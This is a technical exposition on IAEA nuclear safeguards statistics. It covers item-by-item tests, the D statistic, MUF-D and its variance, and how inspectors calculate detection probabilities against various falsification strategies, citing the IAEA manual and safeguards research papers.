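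Estimates from past pairs assume that the operator reported honestly in those periods. Bonner and colleagues write that Grubbs' estimator does not account for falsification and is meant for data with "no evidence of falsification". Burr and colleagues make the same assumption in their overview when they calculate relative differences. But such data can still contain falsification that was too small for the earlier tests to find. The effect of that falsification on later thresholds depends on how the operator distributed it.

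If the operator falsified only some items, the differences scatter more and the random error looks larger. In the 100-item stratum, overstating ten items by 80 units each would raise the apparent random error from 10 units to about 26. Grubbs' method would tend to attribute the increase to the operator, because false entries unrelated to the true contents increase the variance of the operator's data without changing its covariance with the inspector's.

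If the operator falsifies every item in one period but not in others, the random error estimate does not change, but the systematic error appears to grow. Suppose the operator had overstated every item in period 3 of the simulated data above by 2 percent. The average difference for that period would have been 1.14 percent instead of −0.86 percent. A 5 percent test based on the first two periods has a threshold of 1.62 percent, so it would have missed the falsification. After adding period 3 to the data, the inspector would have calculated a new threshold of 1.76 percent, compared with 1.27 percent if the period 3 data had been honest.

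If the operator overstates by the same amount in every period, all the averages shift together. The scatter within and between periods does not increase, so the estimated errors stay the same. An inspector can still find the falsification in the overall average by testing new differences against zero, but one who treats the long-run average as a harmless offset between two instruments and subtracts it will remove the evidence.

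A shortcut in the IAEA manual is more vulnerable. It estimates the systematic error from a single period by squaring the average difference, subtracting the share due to random error, and taking the square root. In the manual's example, two methods measured the plutonium concentration in 20 containers and differed on average by 0.0425 percentage points, which gives a systematic error of 0.029 points. If one party had overstated every container by 0.2 points, the estimate would have been 0.24 points, and nearly all of the falsification would have counted as measurement error. The 5 percent threshold for the average of another 20 containers would then be 1.645 times the past average difference, so an operator who repeated the falsification would usually pass, however large it was.

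Screening the data offers some protection. For a method that uses X-rays to measure uranium and plutonium in solution, the IAEA describes checking data quality and removing outliers before calculating errors. This should catch an 80-unit overstatement where the normal random error is 10, but it would not catch the earlier example's 8 units on every drum.

The target values can serve as an outside benchmark. If a plant's paired data imply much larger errors, the inspector has reason to ask why. The target values come from the same kind of data, but from many plants, so one dishonest operator should have limited influence on them. Inspectors can also measure reference standards to estimate their own errors without using the operator's figures, although according to the IAEA manual, this tends to underestimate random errors.

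Excess error alone is weak evidence of falsification, however, because dark uncertainty also produces it. Suppose a bottom-up calculation for the gamma-ray instrument predicts a random error of 1 percent, and the operator's false entries vary from drum to drum with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The combined error estimated from the paired data would be 2.2 percent, within the 2 to 4 percent that inspectors have found for drums of uranium dioxide.

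## Item-by-item tests and the D test

Once the inspector has estimates of the measurement errors, they can run two kinds of test on the same paired data. An item test checks whether the declared content of a single drum is wrong, while the D test uses the whole sample to check whether the declarations are all slightly wrong in the same direction.

A data set can pass either test and fail the other. The earlier data set with 8 units missing from every drum failed the D test, although no single difference was unusually large. Suppose instead that the sample includes one drum that the operator has emptied and declared full. The difference for that drum is about 100 units, ten times the combined error, but it adds only 333 units to *D*, which is less than the threshold of 445 for a 5 percent false alarm probability.

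### Gross, partial and bias defects

Inspectors use "defect" to mean a statistically significant difference between the declared amount and their own measurement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes three sizes of defect but doesn't set exact percentages. Each size requires a different kind of measurement, and an article in Nuclear Engineering International gives typical uncertainties for these measurements.

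| Defect | What is missing | How the inspector looks for it | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the item's material | Counting items, checking that they emit radiation | None stated (a yes-or-no check) |
| Partial | Some fraction, with the rest still there | Weighing, neutron counting, gamma-ray measurement | 1–10% |
| Bias | A small fraction | Laboratory analysis of material taken from the item | 0.1–1% |

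Laboratory analysis can find all three, but it is slow, and the inspector has to open the item. The agency therefore often divides the sample among two or three methods and makes as few of the most precise measurements as possible. The glossary calls this a nested plan.

### How the item test works

In the version that Burr and colleagues describe, the inspector divides the difference between the two parties' figures by the operator's figure and raises an alarm if the result exceeds three standard deviations:

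$$\frac{O_j - I_j}{O_j} > 3\delta, \qquad \delta = \sqrt{\delta_R^2 + \delta_S^2}$$

The correct divisor would be the true content, but nobody knows it, and the operator's figure is usually closer to it than the inspector's. In the 100-item stratum, errors of 10 and 2 percent combine to 10.2 percent, so a 100-unit drum triggers an alarm if the operator's figure is more than 30.6 units above the inspector's. A drum that the operator reported honestly has a 0.135 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. If the inspector also raises an alarm for differences below −30.6 units, the chance of a false alarm doubles.

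Two things have to happen before the item test detects a falsification. The sample must include a falsified item, and the measurement must then reveal it. Safeguards statisticians call the chances of these events the selection probability and the identification probability. If the operator has falsified *r* of the *N* items and the inspector measures *n*, the probability of missing all of them is

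$$\sum_i A_i B_i, \qquad A_i = \binom{r}{i}\binom{N-r}{n-i}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

where *A*ᵢ, the hypergeometric probability, is the chance that the sample contains exactly *i* falsified items, and *B*ᵢ is the chance that none of those *i* exceeds the threshold. If the errors were independent and each falsified item were overstated by a fraction *x* of its content, *B*ᵢ would be Φ(3 − *x*/δ) raised to the power *i*. The systematic error makes the differences rise and fall together, however, so Burr and colleagues calculate *B*ᵢ from a joint normal distribution that includes it. Earlier calculations had treated all error in item tests as random.

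For planning, the IAEA uses a simpler formula that leaves out identification altogether:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/r}\right)$$

Here β is the acceptable chance of a miss, and *r* is the smallest number of items the operator would have to empty to obtain the target amount. The agency's usual low, medium and high verification levels correspond to detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent. If the target is 900 units and each of the 100 drums holds 100 units, *r* is 9, and the inspector needs to measure 3, 8 or 23 drums, depending on the level. According to the glossary, the actual detection probability may be lower, because the measurements may miss a defect.

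### The same 900 units, spread over more drums

With a sample of 30, the inspector has a 96.6 percent chance of including at least one of nine emptied drums. The test is practically certain to identify an emptied drum in the sample, because a difference of 100 units is far above the threshold of 30.6. The item tests therefore detect the loss about 97 percent of the time.

If the operator instead overstates all 100 drums by 9 units, every drum in the sample is falsified, but each has only a 1.7 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 exceeds it would be 1 − 0.983³⁰, or about 40 percent. Allowing for the shared systematic error reduces this to 39 percent.

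The D test performs much better here. The expected value of *D* is 900 units, or 3.32 standard deviations, and the 5 percent threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, so the detection probability is Φ(1.68), or 95 percent. The detection probability is 81 percent for the nine emptied drums, whose effect on *D* depends on how many of them are in the sample.

Between these extremes, the operator can falsify some of the drums by a moderate amount. The table again treats the errors in the item tests as independent.

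| Drums falsified | Overstatement of each | Detected by item tests | Detected by the D test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 97% | 81% |
| 18 | 50 | 99.9% | 87% |
| 45 | 20 | 88% | 93% |
| 60 | 15 | 69% | 94% |
| 100 | 9 | 40% | 95% |

An operator who takes half the contents of 18 drums is more likely to be caught than one who empties nine, because the sample is more likely to include an altered drum and a 50-unit difference is still easy to detect. The item tests lose power only when the overstatement per drum falls well below their threshold.

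The comparison is fair only if the item tests and the D test raise false alarms about equally often, and here they do. If no data are falsified, the chance that at least one of the 30 drums exceeds the item threshold is about 4 percent, and the D test's false alarm rate is 5 percent. Raising the item tests' overall rate to 5 percent would improve their detection of the 9-unit overstatement only to 46 percent. Burr and colleagues use a stricter threshold of three standard deviations for both tests, at which the D test would detect that overstatement only 63 percent of the time.

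The D test has this advantage because it uses the size of every difference. The item test reduces each one to a yes or a no, so a difference of 25 units counts the same as a difference of zero. With *D*, the inspector can find a small overstatement even when the instrument's error on a single drum is larger. But if the systematic error were 6 units instead of 2, the D test would detect the same falsification only 42 percent of the time.

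The item tests do better than the D test when the operator falsifies a few items by large amounts and the measurements are poor. Burr and colleagues consider a stratum of 200 items of 15 kg each, with a combined error of about 16 percent per item. The operator overstates ten items by 8 kg each, and the inspector measures 30 items. They print detection probabilities of 0.65 for the D test and 0.27 for the item tests, but conclude that the D test does worse. They appear to have swapped the figures, since calculating from their inputs gives about 0.64 for the item tests and 0.27 for the D test. The D test reaches 0.27 only because the threshold is one standard deviation, which an honest operator would exceed 16 percent of the time. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, its detection probability would be about 0.11.

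Item tests can also expose offsetting entries. In the earlier example, where the operator overstated 50 drums by 30 units and understated the other 50 by the same amount, the D test raised an alarm about one time in five. The sample contains about 15 overstated drums, each with a 48 percent chance of failing the item test, so an alarm from the item tests is practically certain.

Both the 97 percent figure and the planning formula assume that all the drums hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) drops this assumption and considers an operator who empties as few items as possible. If half the drums hold 50 units and half hold 150, the operator can remove 900 units by emptying six of the larger drums. A sample of 30 drums then includes at least one of those six 89 percent of the time.

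### Running both tests

An inspector doesn't know in advance how an operator would falsify the records, so there is a good case for running both the item tests and the D test. But each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. In the 100-item stratum, the false alarm rate is about 4 percent for the item tests and about 5 percent for the D test, and the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 8 percent. This is slightly less than the sum of the two rates because both tests use the same measurements and sometimes raise false alarms together.

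To keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5 percent, the inspector can divide that 5 percent between the tests. Giving the D test 2.5 percent raises its threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations. Dividing the other 2.5 percent among 30 drums gives each 0.083 percent, which raises the item threshold from 3 to 3.14. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 5 percent however closely the tests are related.

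| Tests | Total false alarm rate | Nine drums emptied | All drums overstated by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item tests only | 4% | 97% | 40% |
| D test only | 5% | 81% | 95% |
| Both, original thresholds | 8% | 97% | 96% |
| Both, raised thresholds | just under 5% | 97% | 92% |

Compared with the D test alone, the adjusted combination loses 3 percentage points against the small overstatement and gains 16 against the emptied drums.

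The IAEA's sampling plans have assumed that the inspector uses only item-by-item tests. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) analysed two alternatives. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) then examined plans in which the inspector also calculates *D* for the stratum. Because *D* is better at detecting bias defects, the paper investigated whether adding it would let the inspector measure fewer items and still achieve the required detection probability.

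In the 100-item stratum, the D test would greatly reduce the number of drums the inspector has to measure. Suppose the inspector wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the 9-unit overstatement. Item tests with a threshold of three standard deviations cannot reach that level. Even if the inspector measured all 100 drums, the detection probability would be only 82 percent, and the false alarm rate would rise to about 13 percent. A D test with a 2.5 percent false alarm rate requires measuring 27 drums. A sample of that size also has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of nine emptied drums. The reduction would be smaller if the systematic error were larger.

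Plants have many strata, and testing each one separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If an inspector runs a D test at 5 percent in each of ten strata with no falsification, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent when errors are independent across strata. To keep that overall chance at 5 percent, the inspector can run each test at 0.5 percent, which raises the threshold from 445 to 698 units in a stratum like the one above. The chance of detecting the 900-unit falsification then falls from 95 to 77 percent.

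The acceptable total false alarm probability depends on the consequences of an alarm. The IAEA glossary gives 1 percent as an example of a false alarm probability, chosen to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate. A false alarm is not in itself an accusation, but it takes time to investigate and sometimes requires an additional sampling plan. Measuring the drum again will usually resolve a false alarm caused by random error, but not one caused by systematic error.

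### Simulated inspections

The IAEA measures the effectiveness of its inspections by their detection probability. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021), this is most commonly defined as the chance of identifying at least one defective item when one significant quantity is missing. Under that definition, a D test that reveals a shift across the whole stratum without identifying a particular item does not count as a detection. The agency's experts calculate the probability for a range of scenarios, from a few gross defects to many small ones, and report the lowest.

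The formulas become complicated when an inspector uses several instruments and an operator takes different amounts from different items. A computer can instead simulate many inspections, each time setting up a stratum with some falsified items, drawing a random sample, applying the measurements and recording whether any of them reveals a defect. The share of simulated inspections that find a defect estimates the detection probability.

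Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, built such a simulation at the IAEA, Brookhaven National Laboratory and other institutions. Its inputs are typical inspection data: the amount of material in the stratum, the number of items, the number of measurements for each type of defect and their relative errors. They varied the diverted amount from zero to two significant quantities, in steps of 0.01 of a significant quantity (80 g for plutonium) for bulk material. For solid items, the step was the smallest piece someone could realistically remove, such as a fuel pin or plate. After checking the results against the IAEA's formulas, they tested the agency's usual assumption that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. They found that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements depended on this assumption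 in complicated ways.

A companion paper, *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling Plans* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021), simulates a pond of 2,500 spent reactor fuel assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter needs 384 pins for one significant quantity. The inspector checks 25 assemblies with a gamma-ray tomography system that can reveal a single missing pin. The inspector checks another 65 with a digital camera that records the glow of the fuel in water and reveals a loss of about 30 percent or more. The inspector checks the last 10 with a simpler viewing device that reveals only an assembly with no pins left.

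The detection probability is lowest, at 13 percent, when the diverter takes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. That number of pins is just below the camera's detection limit, so only the 25 tomography measurements can reveal the loss. If the diverter took one more pin from each assembly, the 65 camera measurements could also detect the loss, and the probability would rise to 40 percent. Emptying four assemblies gives 15 percent, while taking a single pin from each of 384 assemblies gives 98 percent, because the tomography sample would almost certainly include at least one of those assemblies. A plan with several instruments is therefore weakest against diversions just below the detection limit of one of them. Game theory can be used to analyze how a diverter would exploit this.

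Joyce and colleagues also tried unequal removal in a pond of 2,000 assemblies, using a larger inspection plan that detects the worst equal removal half the time. When the diverter took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others, the detection probability rose to 91 percent. The diverter gained nothing by mixing in this case, but mixing might help in others.

The same scenario exposed an error in an earlier calculation, which had found that the result depended on the order of the measurements. The simulation gave 91 percent in either order. Joyce and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a formula that omitted the ten heavily falsified assemblies when the tomography measurements came second. They also proved that the order never matters in scenarios of this type.

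The sharp detection limits in these examples are a simplification. Gazze and colleagues tested a hand-held detector, the HM-5, on research-reactor fuel while removing plates one at a time. They fitted its performance with a logistic curve, in which the chance of identifying a defect rises gradually with the amount missing. Replacing the sharp limits with normally distributed errors in the mixed fuel-pond scenario changed the result only from 91 to 92 percent.

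To find the detection probability for a whole plant, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of a miss in each stratum and subtracts the product from 1. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model For Safeguards Inspection* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with detection probabilities of 50 and 60 percent in two strata and zero in eight others. The probability of missing both falsifications is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the plant's detection probability is 80 percent. This calculation requires the strata to be independent, which they are not when a systematic error affects several of them.

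## The MUF-D statistic

A loss appears in MUF if the operator keeps true records and in *D* if the operator falsifies them. The inspector can subtract *D* from MUF to get one number that responds in both cases. In the IAEA manual, a test of this number is preferred to separate tests of *D* and MUF. Avenhaus (1981) also examined this choice in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*.

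### Why the subtraction works

Let *T* be the true content of a stratum and *F* the amount by which the operator overstates it, so that the declared content is *T* + *F*. Without measurement error, and with the signs *A* that each stratum has in the material balance,

$$\text{MUF} = \sum_k A_k T_k + \sum_k A_k F_k, \qquad D = \sum_k A_k F_k$$

$$\text{MUF} - D = \sum_k A_k T_k$$

Subtracting *D* from MUF gives the true imbalance, which is the balance the operator would have reported with true figures. If false entries have lowered MUF, *D* is negative, so subtracting it raises the total again.

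The IAEA manual shows this with the plant used earlier, which should end the period with 700 units. The operator removes 100 units in every row below except the first.

| What the operator does | MUF | D | MUF-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps true records | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overstates shipments by 20 and closing inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Overstates closing inventory by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
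| Understates opening inventory by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Understates opening inventory by 100 and closing inventory by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

With measurement error and a sample, these figures are averages, and a single MUF-D will be higher or lower.

The IAEA now uses the same quantity, which its glossary calls the inspector's estimate of MUF, or IMUF. The inspector estimates the total for each stratum from the sample and the declared total, then calculates the balance from these estimates. For a stratum with a declared total of 10,000 units and a *D* of 990, the inspector would enter 9,010. The resulting balance is algebraically equal to MUF-D.

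### The variance of MUF-D

The operator's measurement errors are in both MUF and *D*, so some of them cancel when *D* is used to correct MUF. The correction therefore doesn't necessarily make the result less precise, even though *D* is usually less precise than MUF. If the two had independent errors, their variances would add.

To see which ones, take a stratum of *N* items of which the inspector measures *n*. Both parties' figures can contain a common systematic error *S_C*, for instance because they draw samples with the same equipment. Each party also has a systematic error and a random error of its own:

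$$O_j = \mu_j + S_C + S_O + R_{Oj}, \qquad I_j = \mu_j + S_C + S_I + R_{Ij}$$

If the stratum is on the positive side of the balance, its errors enter the three statistics as follows:

$$\text{MUF}: \quad N S_C + N S_O + \sum_{\text{all}} R_O$$

$$D: \quad N S_O - N S_I + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (R_O - R_I)$$

$$\text{MUF} - D: \quad N S_C + N S_I + \Big(\sum_{\text{all}} R_O - \frac{N}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} R_O\Big) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} R_I$$

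Subtracting *D* from MUF cancels the operator's own systematic error and introduces the inspector's. The error they share remains because *D* does not contain it. The operator's random errors cancel only in part, because the sample's average error differs from that of the whole stratum. If the inspector measures every item, the bracketed term is zero and MUF-D contains none of the operator's own errors.

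In the 100-item stratum with 30 items measured, the combined random and systematic errors were 10 and 2 units. Let the operator's share of these be 6 and 1.2 units and the inspector's 8 and 1.6, and add a shared systematic error of 1 unit. The variances are then:

| Source of error | MUF | D | MUF-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared systematic | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Operator's systematic | 14,400 | 14,400 | 0 |
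| Operator's random | 3,600 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Inspector's systematic | 0 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| Inspector's random | 0 | 21,333 | 21,333 |
| Total | 28,000 | 73,333 | 65,333 |

The IAEA manual proves a general rule that gives the last total from the other two:

$$V(\text{MUF}-D) = V(D) - V(\text{MUF}) + 2V_0$$

*V*₀ is the part of MUF's variance that comes from shared systematic errors. Here it is 10,000, which gives 73,333 − 28,000 + 20,000 = 65,333. *V*₀ is added twice because V(MUF) includes the shared error but V(*D*) does not. The first *V*₀ offsets the shared error removed by subtracting V(MUF), and the second accounts for the shared error in MUF-D.

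MUF-D is therefore only as good as the inspector's instruments, since any bias in them passes into it in full.

### Two worked examples

The IAEA manual applies the rule to its uranium fuel plant and its plant for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel.

| | Uranium plant | Mixed fuel plant |
|---|---|---|
| V(MUF) | 45,010 kg² | 10.73 kg² |
| V(D) | 85,993 kg² | 27.30 kg² |
| V₀ | 0 | 2.23 kg² |
| V(MUF-D) | 40,983 kg² | 21.04 kg² |
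| Standard deviation of MUF-D | 202 kg | 4.59 kg |
| Correlation between MUF and D | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5 percent threshold for MUF-D | 333 kg | 7.5 kg |

At the uranium plant, MUF-D is slightly more precise than MUF, even though MUF has a standard deviation of 212 kg and *D* has one of 293 kg. If their errors were independent, MUF-D would have a standard deviation of 362 kg. When *V*₀ is zero, correcting MUF improves its precision whenever V(*D*) is less than twice V(MUF), as it narrowly is here. *V*₀ is zero at this plant, although both parties use the same sampling technique, because the technique adds no systematic error.

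At the mixed fuel plant, the correction makes the figure less precise, raising the standard deviation from 3.28 to 4.59 kg. An inspector who left out the 2*V*₀ term, which accounts for the shared sampling error, would calculate a standard deviation of 4.07 kg and set the threshold at 6.7 kg. An honest operator would exceed that threshold 7 percent of the time instead of 5.

The manual also uses MUF-D to estimate how much is missing. Suppose MUF at the mixed fuel plant is 4.212 kg of plutonium and *D* is −3.617 kg. MUF-D is then 7.829 kg, just above its 5 percent threshold, although neither MUF nor *D* exceeds its own threshold. The 90 percent confidence interval for the true imbalance runs from 0.3 to 15.4 kg. The inspector can conclude that some plutonium is probably missing, but can say little about whether the amount is more or less than a significant quantity.

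In a second case, at the uranium plant, MUF is 21.2 kg of uranium-235 and *D* is −11.4 kg, so MUF-D is 32.6 kg, with a 95 percent interval from 21.2 to 44.0 kg. The goal there is to detect a loss of 75 kg, so the inspector can conclude that there is an imbalance and that it is well below the goal amount.

### How partial falsification widens the distribution

The variances so far assume honest records. As described earlier, *D* varies more if the operator falsifies only some items in a stratum. For a loss *M* spread equally over *r* falsified items, this adds

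$$\frac{M^2}{n}\left(\frac{N}{r}-1\right)\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

to the variance of *D*. MUF doesn't depend on the sample, so the variance of MUF-D rises by the same amount. The extra term is zero if the operator falsifies every item or the inspector measures every item, and it grows as the operator concentrates the loss in fewer items. When half the items are false and the sample is a small part of the stratum, it is close to *M*²/*n*. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, obtain the same term for a whole inventory in which the operator falsifies half of each stratum.

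*The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* (Franklin, 1984) divides the variance of *D* into two parts. One comes from sampling a limited set of discrepancies between the two parties' figures, regardless of whether diversion, clerical mistakes or the operator's measurement errors caused them. The other comes from the inspector's measurement error. Franklin also shows how to estimate the total variance after an inspection from the declared values, the inspector's results and the known uncertainty of the inspector's measurements.

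Planners have to choose a sample size before they have any results, so they must assume a value for the variance of *D*. The IAEA manual multiplies the random part of this variance by an inflation factor, commonly 4, which it describes as a reasonable upper bound. A factor of 4 corresponds to falsifying items by about 3.5 times the random error of one item. The formula above gives this factor if the operator falsifies half the items, the worst case for a given overstatement per item. The sampling term then multiplies the random variance by about 1 + 3.5²/4, or 4.

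The choice of factor greatly affects the inspector's workload. For a planned test of MUF-D at the uranium plant, with a 5 percent false alarm probability and a 97.5 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg, the manual gives a sample size of 37 with a factor of 4. With a factor of 1, which means no inflation, the same formula gives 15.

A factor of 4 is an upper bound only for small overstatements. In the 100-item stratum, overstating ten drums by 80 units each, which is eight times the combined random error, multiplies the random variance by about 5. In the manual, the item tests cover discrepancies this large.

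### The chance of detection

If σ₀ is the standard deviation of MUF-D for honest records and σ₁ the one under falsification, then

$$\text{detection probability} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M - z\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

In the IAEA manual's method for evaluating a plan, the inflation factor increases with the amount falsified. The factor is 1 plus the ratio of that amount to the systematic standard deviation of *D*, up to a maximum of 4. This relationship is assumed for simplicity and ignores how many items the operator falsifies.

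In one example, the uranium plant has a loss of 900 kg, and the planned inspection sends about 40 samples to a single laboratory. The standard deviation of MUF-D for unfalsified records is then about 305 kg instead of 202 kg, and the 5 percent threshold is 501 kg. The two middle rows below are from the manual, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Removed with true records (kg) | Hidden by false entries (kg) | Standard deviation of MUF-D (kg) | Detection probability |
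|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 305 | 90% |
| 800 | 100 | 331 | 89% |
| 500 | 400 | 400 | 84% |
| 0 | 900 | 493 | 79% |

The expected MUF-D is 900 kg in every row, so the statistic reflects the whole loss. But the probability of an alarm falls as the operator hides more of the loss with false entries, because the distribution widens and more of its lower tail lies below the threshold.

The effect reverses when the loss is smaller than the threshold. In the manual's example at the mixed fuel plant, an operator hides 5 kg of plutonium with false entries and removes another 1.5 kg with true records. At a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, the threshold is 9.0 kg, and the test detects this 6.5 kg loss with a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.29 without the inflation. MUF-D must be well above its average to trigger an alarm, and a wider distribution makes that more likely.

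A diverter therefore gains from a wider distribution only if he expects to be caught more than half the time. Avenhaus and colleagues found the same threshold for the D test, using data from a German plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. The operator did better to falsify every item slightly when the detection probability was below 50 percent, and to falsify only some items by larger amounts when it was above 50 percent, hoping that the inspector would not select those items.

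### When the distribution is no longer normal

Partial falsification also changes the shape of the distribution. Each falsified drum in the sample moves MUF-D by a fixed amount, so the distribution is a mixture of bell curves, one for each possible number of falsified drums in the sample. The mixture is nearly normal when the curves lie close together and has separate peaks when they lie far apart.

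*D* multiplies each difference by *N*/*n*, so small samples spread the curves further apart. Suppose the operator empties eight of the 100 drums and declares them full, and the inspector measures only ten. Each emptied drum in the sample raises MUF-D by 1,000 units. The sample has a 42 percent chance of containing none of the eight, in which case MUF-D averages zero, and a 40 percent chance of containing exactly one. Overall, MUF-D averages 800 units, the true loss, but most results cluster around 0 or 1,000.

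The table compares three ways of calculating the chance of detecting an 800-unit loss at a 5 percent false alarm probability. It uses the measurement errors from the variance table and assumes that every other figure in the plant's balance is exact.

| Inspection and falsification | Ignoring the inflation | Inflated variance, assumed normal | Exact mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 drums measured, ten overstated by 80 | 93% | 80% | 80% |
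| 10 drums measured, eight emptied | 71% | 59% | 55% |
| 10 drums measured, eight emptied, errors half as large | 99.7% | 73% | 60% |

In the first row, correcting the variance is enough. In the last row, a planner who ignored the variance inflation would expect the inspector to miss the loss three times in a thousand, but the actual rate is four times in ten. Better instruments make the simple calculation more misleading here because they reduce the measurement error without changing the chance that the sample contains no emptied drum. Even the normal distribution with the right variance gives a result 13 percentage points too high.

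*Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that detection probabilities "can be far too optimistic" if planners calculate them using the standard deviation for honest records and assuming a normal distribution. The paper splits the variance of MUF-D into three components and traces an inspection's sensitivity to different kinds of falsification to these components, which helps planners decide where extra measurements would help most.

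### Losses that MUF-D misses

According to the IAEA manual, MUF-D reacts to the total amount diverted, whatever the strategy, but this holds only for material that was available for the inspector to measure. Suppose the operator declares 900 units of opening inventory, 500 of receipts, 800 of shipments and 600 of closing inventory, so MUF is zero. If the plant really held 1,000 units when the inspector measured the opening inventory, *D* is −100 and MUF-D is 100. If the operator removed 100 units before the inspector arrived, the declaration matches the 900 units that remain, so *D* and MUF-D are both zero.

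The declared figures and the amount taken are the same in both cases. To find the earlier removal, the inspector needs a figure from outside this balance, such as the previous period's closing inventory.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the inspector cannot measure a whole stratum. The IAEA glossary's procedure is to use the operator's figure for that stratum, so any falsification in it remains in the balance. In the earlier case, where the operator overstated shipments by 20 units and closing inventory by 30, an inspector who measured everything except the shipments would calculate a *D* of −30. MUF-D would then be 80, which leaves out 20 of the missing units. The glossary therefore limits its claim for the statistic to balances where the inspector has measured most of the major strata.

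Meeting that condition can be difficult at a modern plant. *International safeguards for a modern MOX (mixed-oxide) fuel fabrication facility*, a Los Alamos study that calculated the standard deviation of MUF-D for a plant design, notes that remote automated processing protects workers from radiation but limits access for measurements and inspections. Comparing the sender's and receiver's figures can help with material entering or leaving the plant, but Avenhaus and colleagues point out that inventories have no such substitute for independent measurement.

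Tampering with shared sampling equipment, which leaves *D* unchanged, also defeats MUF-D. If the tampering makes both parties overstate the closing inventory, MUF falls by the overstated amount. The operator can then remove that much material, and the expected MUF-D will still be zero. The term *V*₀ does not account for this because it covers only accidental errors that average zero over many calibrations.

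## Rival tests on the same data

After an inspection, the inspector has values for MUF and *D* and must decide whether together they justify an alarm. In the double test, which Avenhaus and Nakicenovic used, the inspector compares each value with its own threshold and raises an alarm if either crosses it. The inspector can instead test MUF-D alone. A third option is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better some amount of loss and falsification would explain the two values than measurement error would.

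A fair comparison of the tests has to hold the total false alarm probability fixed. Which test does better also depends on how the diverter divides the loss between removal with true records and falsification, and the inspector doesn't know that division.

### The correlation between MUF and D

MUF and *D* tend to rise and fall together because both contain the operator's measurement errors. A scale that reads high on receipts, for example, raises both. The IAEA manual gives the covariance as

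$$\mathrm{cov}(\text{MUF}, D) = V(\text{MUF}) - V_0$$

This is the variance of MUF minus the part from shared errors. In the 100-item stratum it is 28,000 − 10,000 = 18,000, and the correlation is about 0.40.

An operator's error shifts MUF and *D* in the same direction, but diversion makes MUF larger or *D* more negative. An error that moves MUF towards its alarm threshold therefore moves *D* away from its own, and the two tests almost never raise a false alarm together. At the manual's uranium plant, two tests with false alarm probabilities of 2.53 percent each would give a total of 5 percent if they were independent. With the actual correlation, the total is 5.06 percent. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic likewise found that they could ignore the correlation in practice for the Buffalo plant.

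### Where each test draws the line

Each inspection result can be plotted as a point on a graph with MUF on the vertical axis and −*D* on the horizontal axis. Removing material but keeping true records moves the point up, and falsification moves it to the right. When the operator has done neither, the results form an elliptical cloud around zero that slopes down to the right, because MUF and −*D* tend to move in opposite directions.

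The double test accepts every point below a horizontal line and to the left of a vertical one. The MUF-D test accepts every point below a diagonal line on which MUF and −*D* add up to the threshold. The boundary of the likelihood-ratio test follows an ellipse where the data suggest both loss and falsification, and straight lines where the best estimate of one of them is zero.

In the 100-item stratum, with a false-alarm probability of 2.5 percent for each half of the double test, the thresholds are 328 units for MUF and −531 for *D*. A 5 percent test of MUF-D has a threshold of 420. If MUF is 300 and *D* is −300, the double test raises no alarm, but the MUF-D test does, because MUF-D is 600. If MUF is 350 and *D* is 50, the double test raises an alarm, but the MUF-D test does not, because MUF-D is only 300. The positive *D* suggests that the operator's errors have inflated MUF.

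### The manual's two examples

The IAEA manual compares the double test with MUF-D at its uranium plant and its mixed fuel plant. In both comparisons the inspector also runs item tests, so the diverter can divide the loss among small false entries, large false entries that the item tests might find, and removal with true records. Both procedures use the same item tests, which the manual assumes never raise a false alarm.

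At the uranium plant, the goal is to detect a loss of 1,500 kg with a 5 percent false alarm probability. The inspector plans the item tests so that they would miss a diverter who hid the whole amount in large false entries 5 percent of the time. If the diverter hides only a share *a* of the amount that way, the probability of escaping the item tests is 0.05 to the power *a*.

The diverter's best strategy against MUF-D is to hide 1,050 kg with large false entries and remove 450 kg without falsifying the records. The diverter then has a 0.05^0.7, or 0.123, chance of escaping the item tests and a 0.566 chance of escaping the MUF-D test. Multiplying these gives a 0.07 chance of escaping both.

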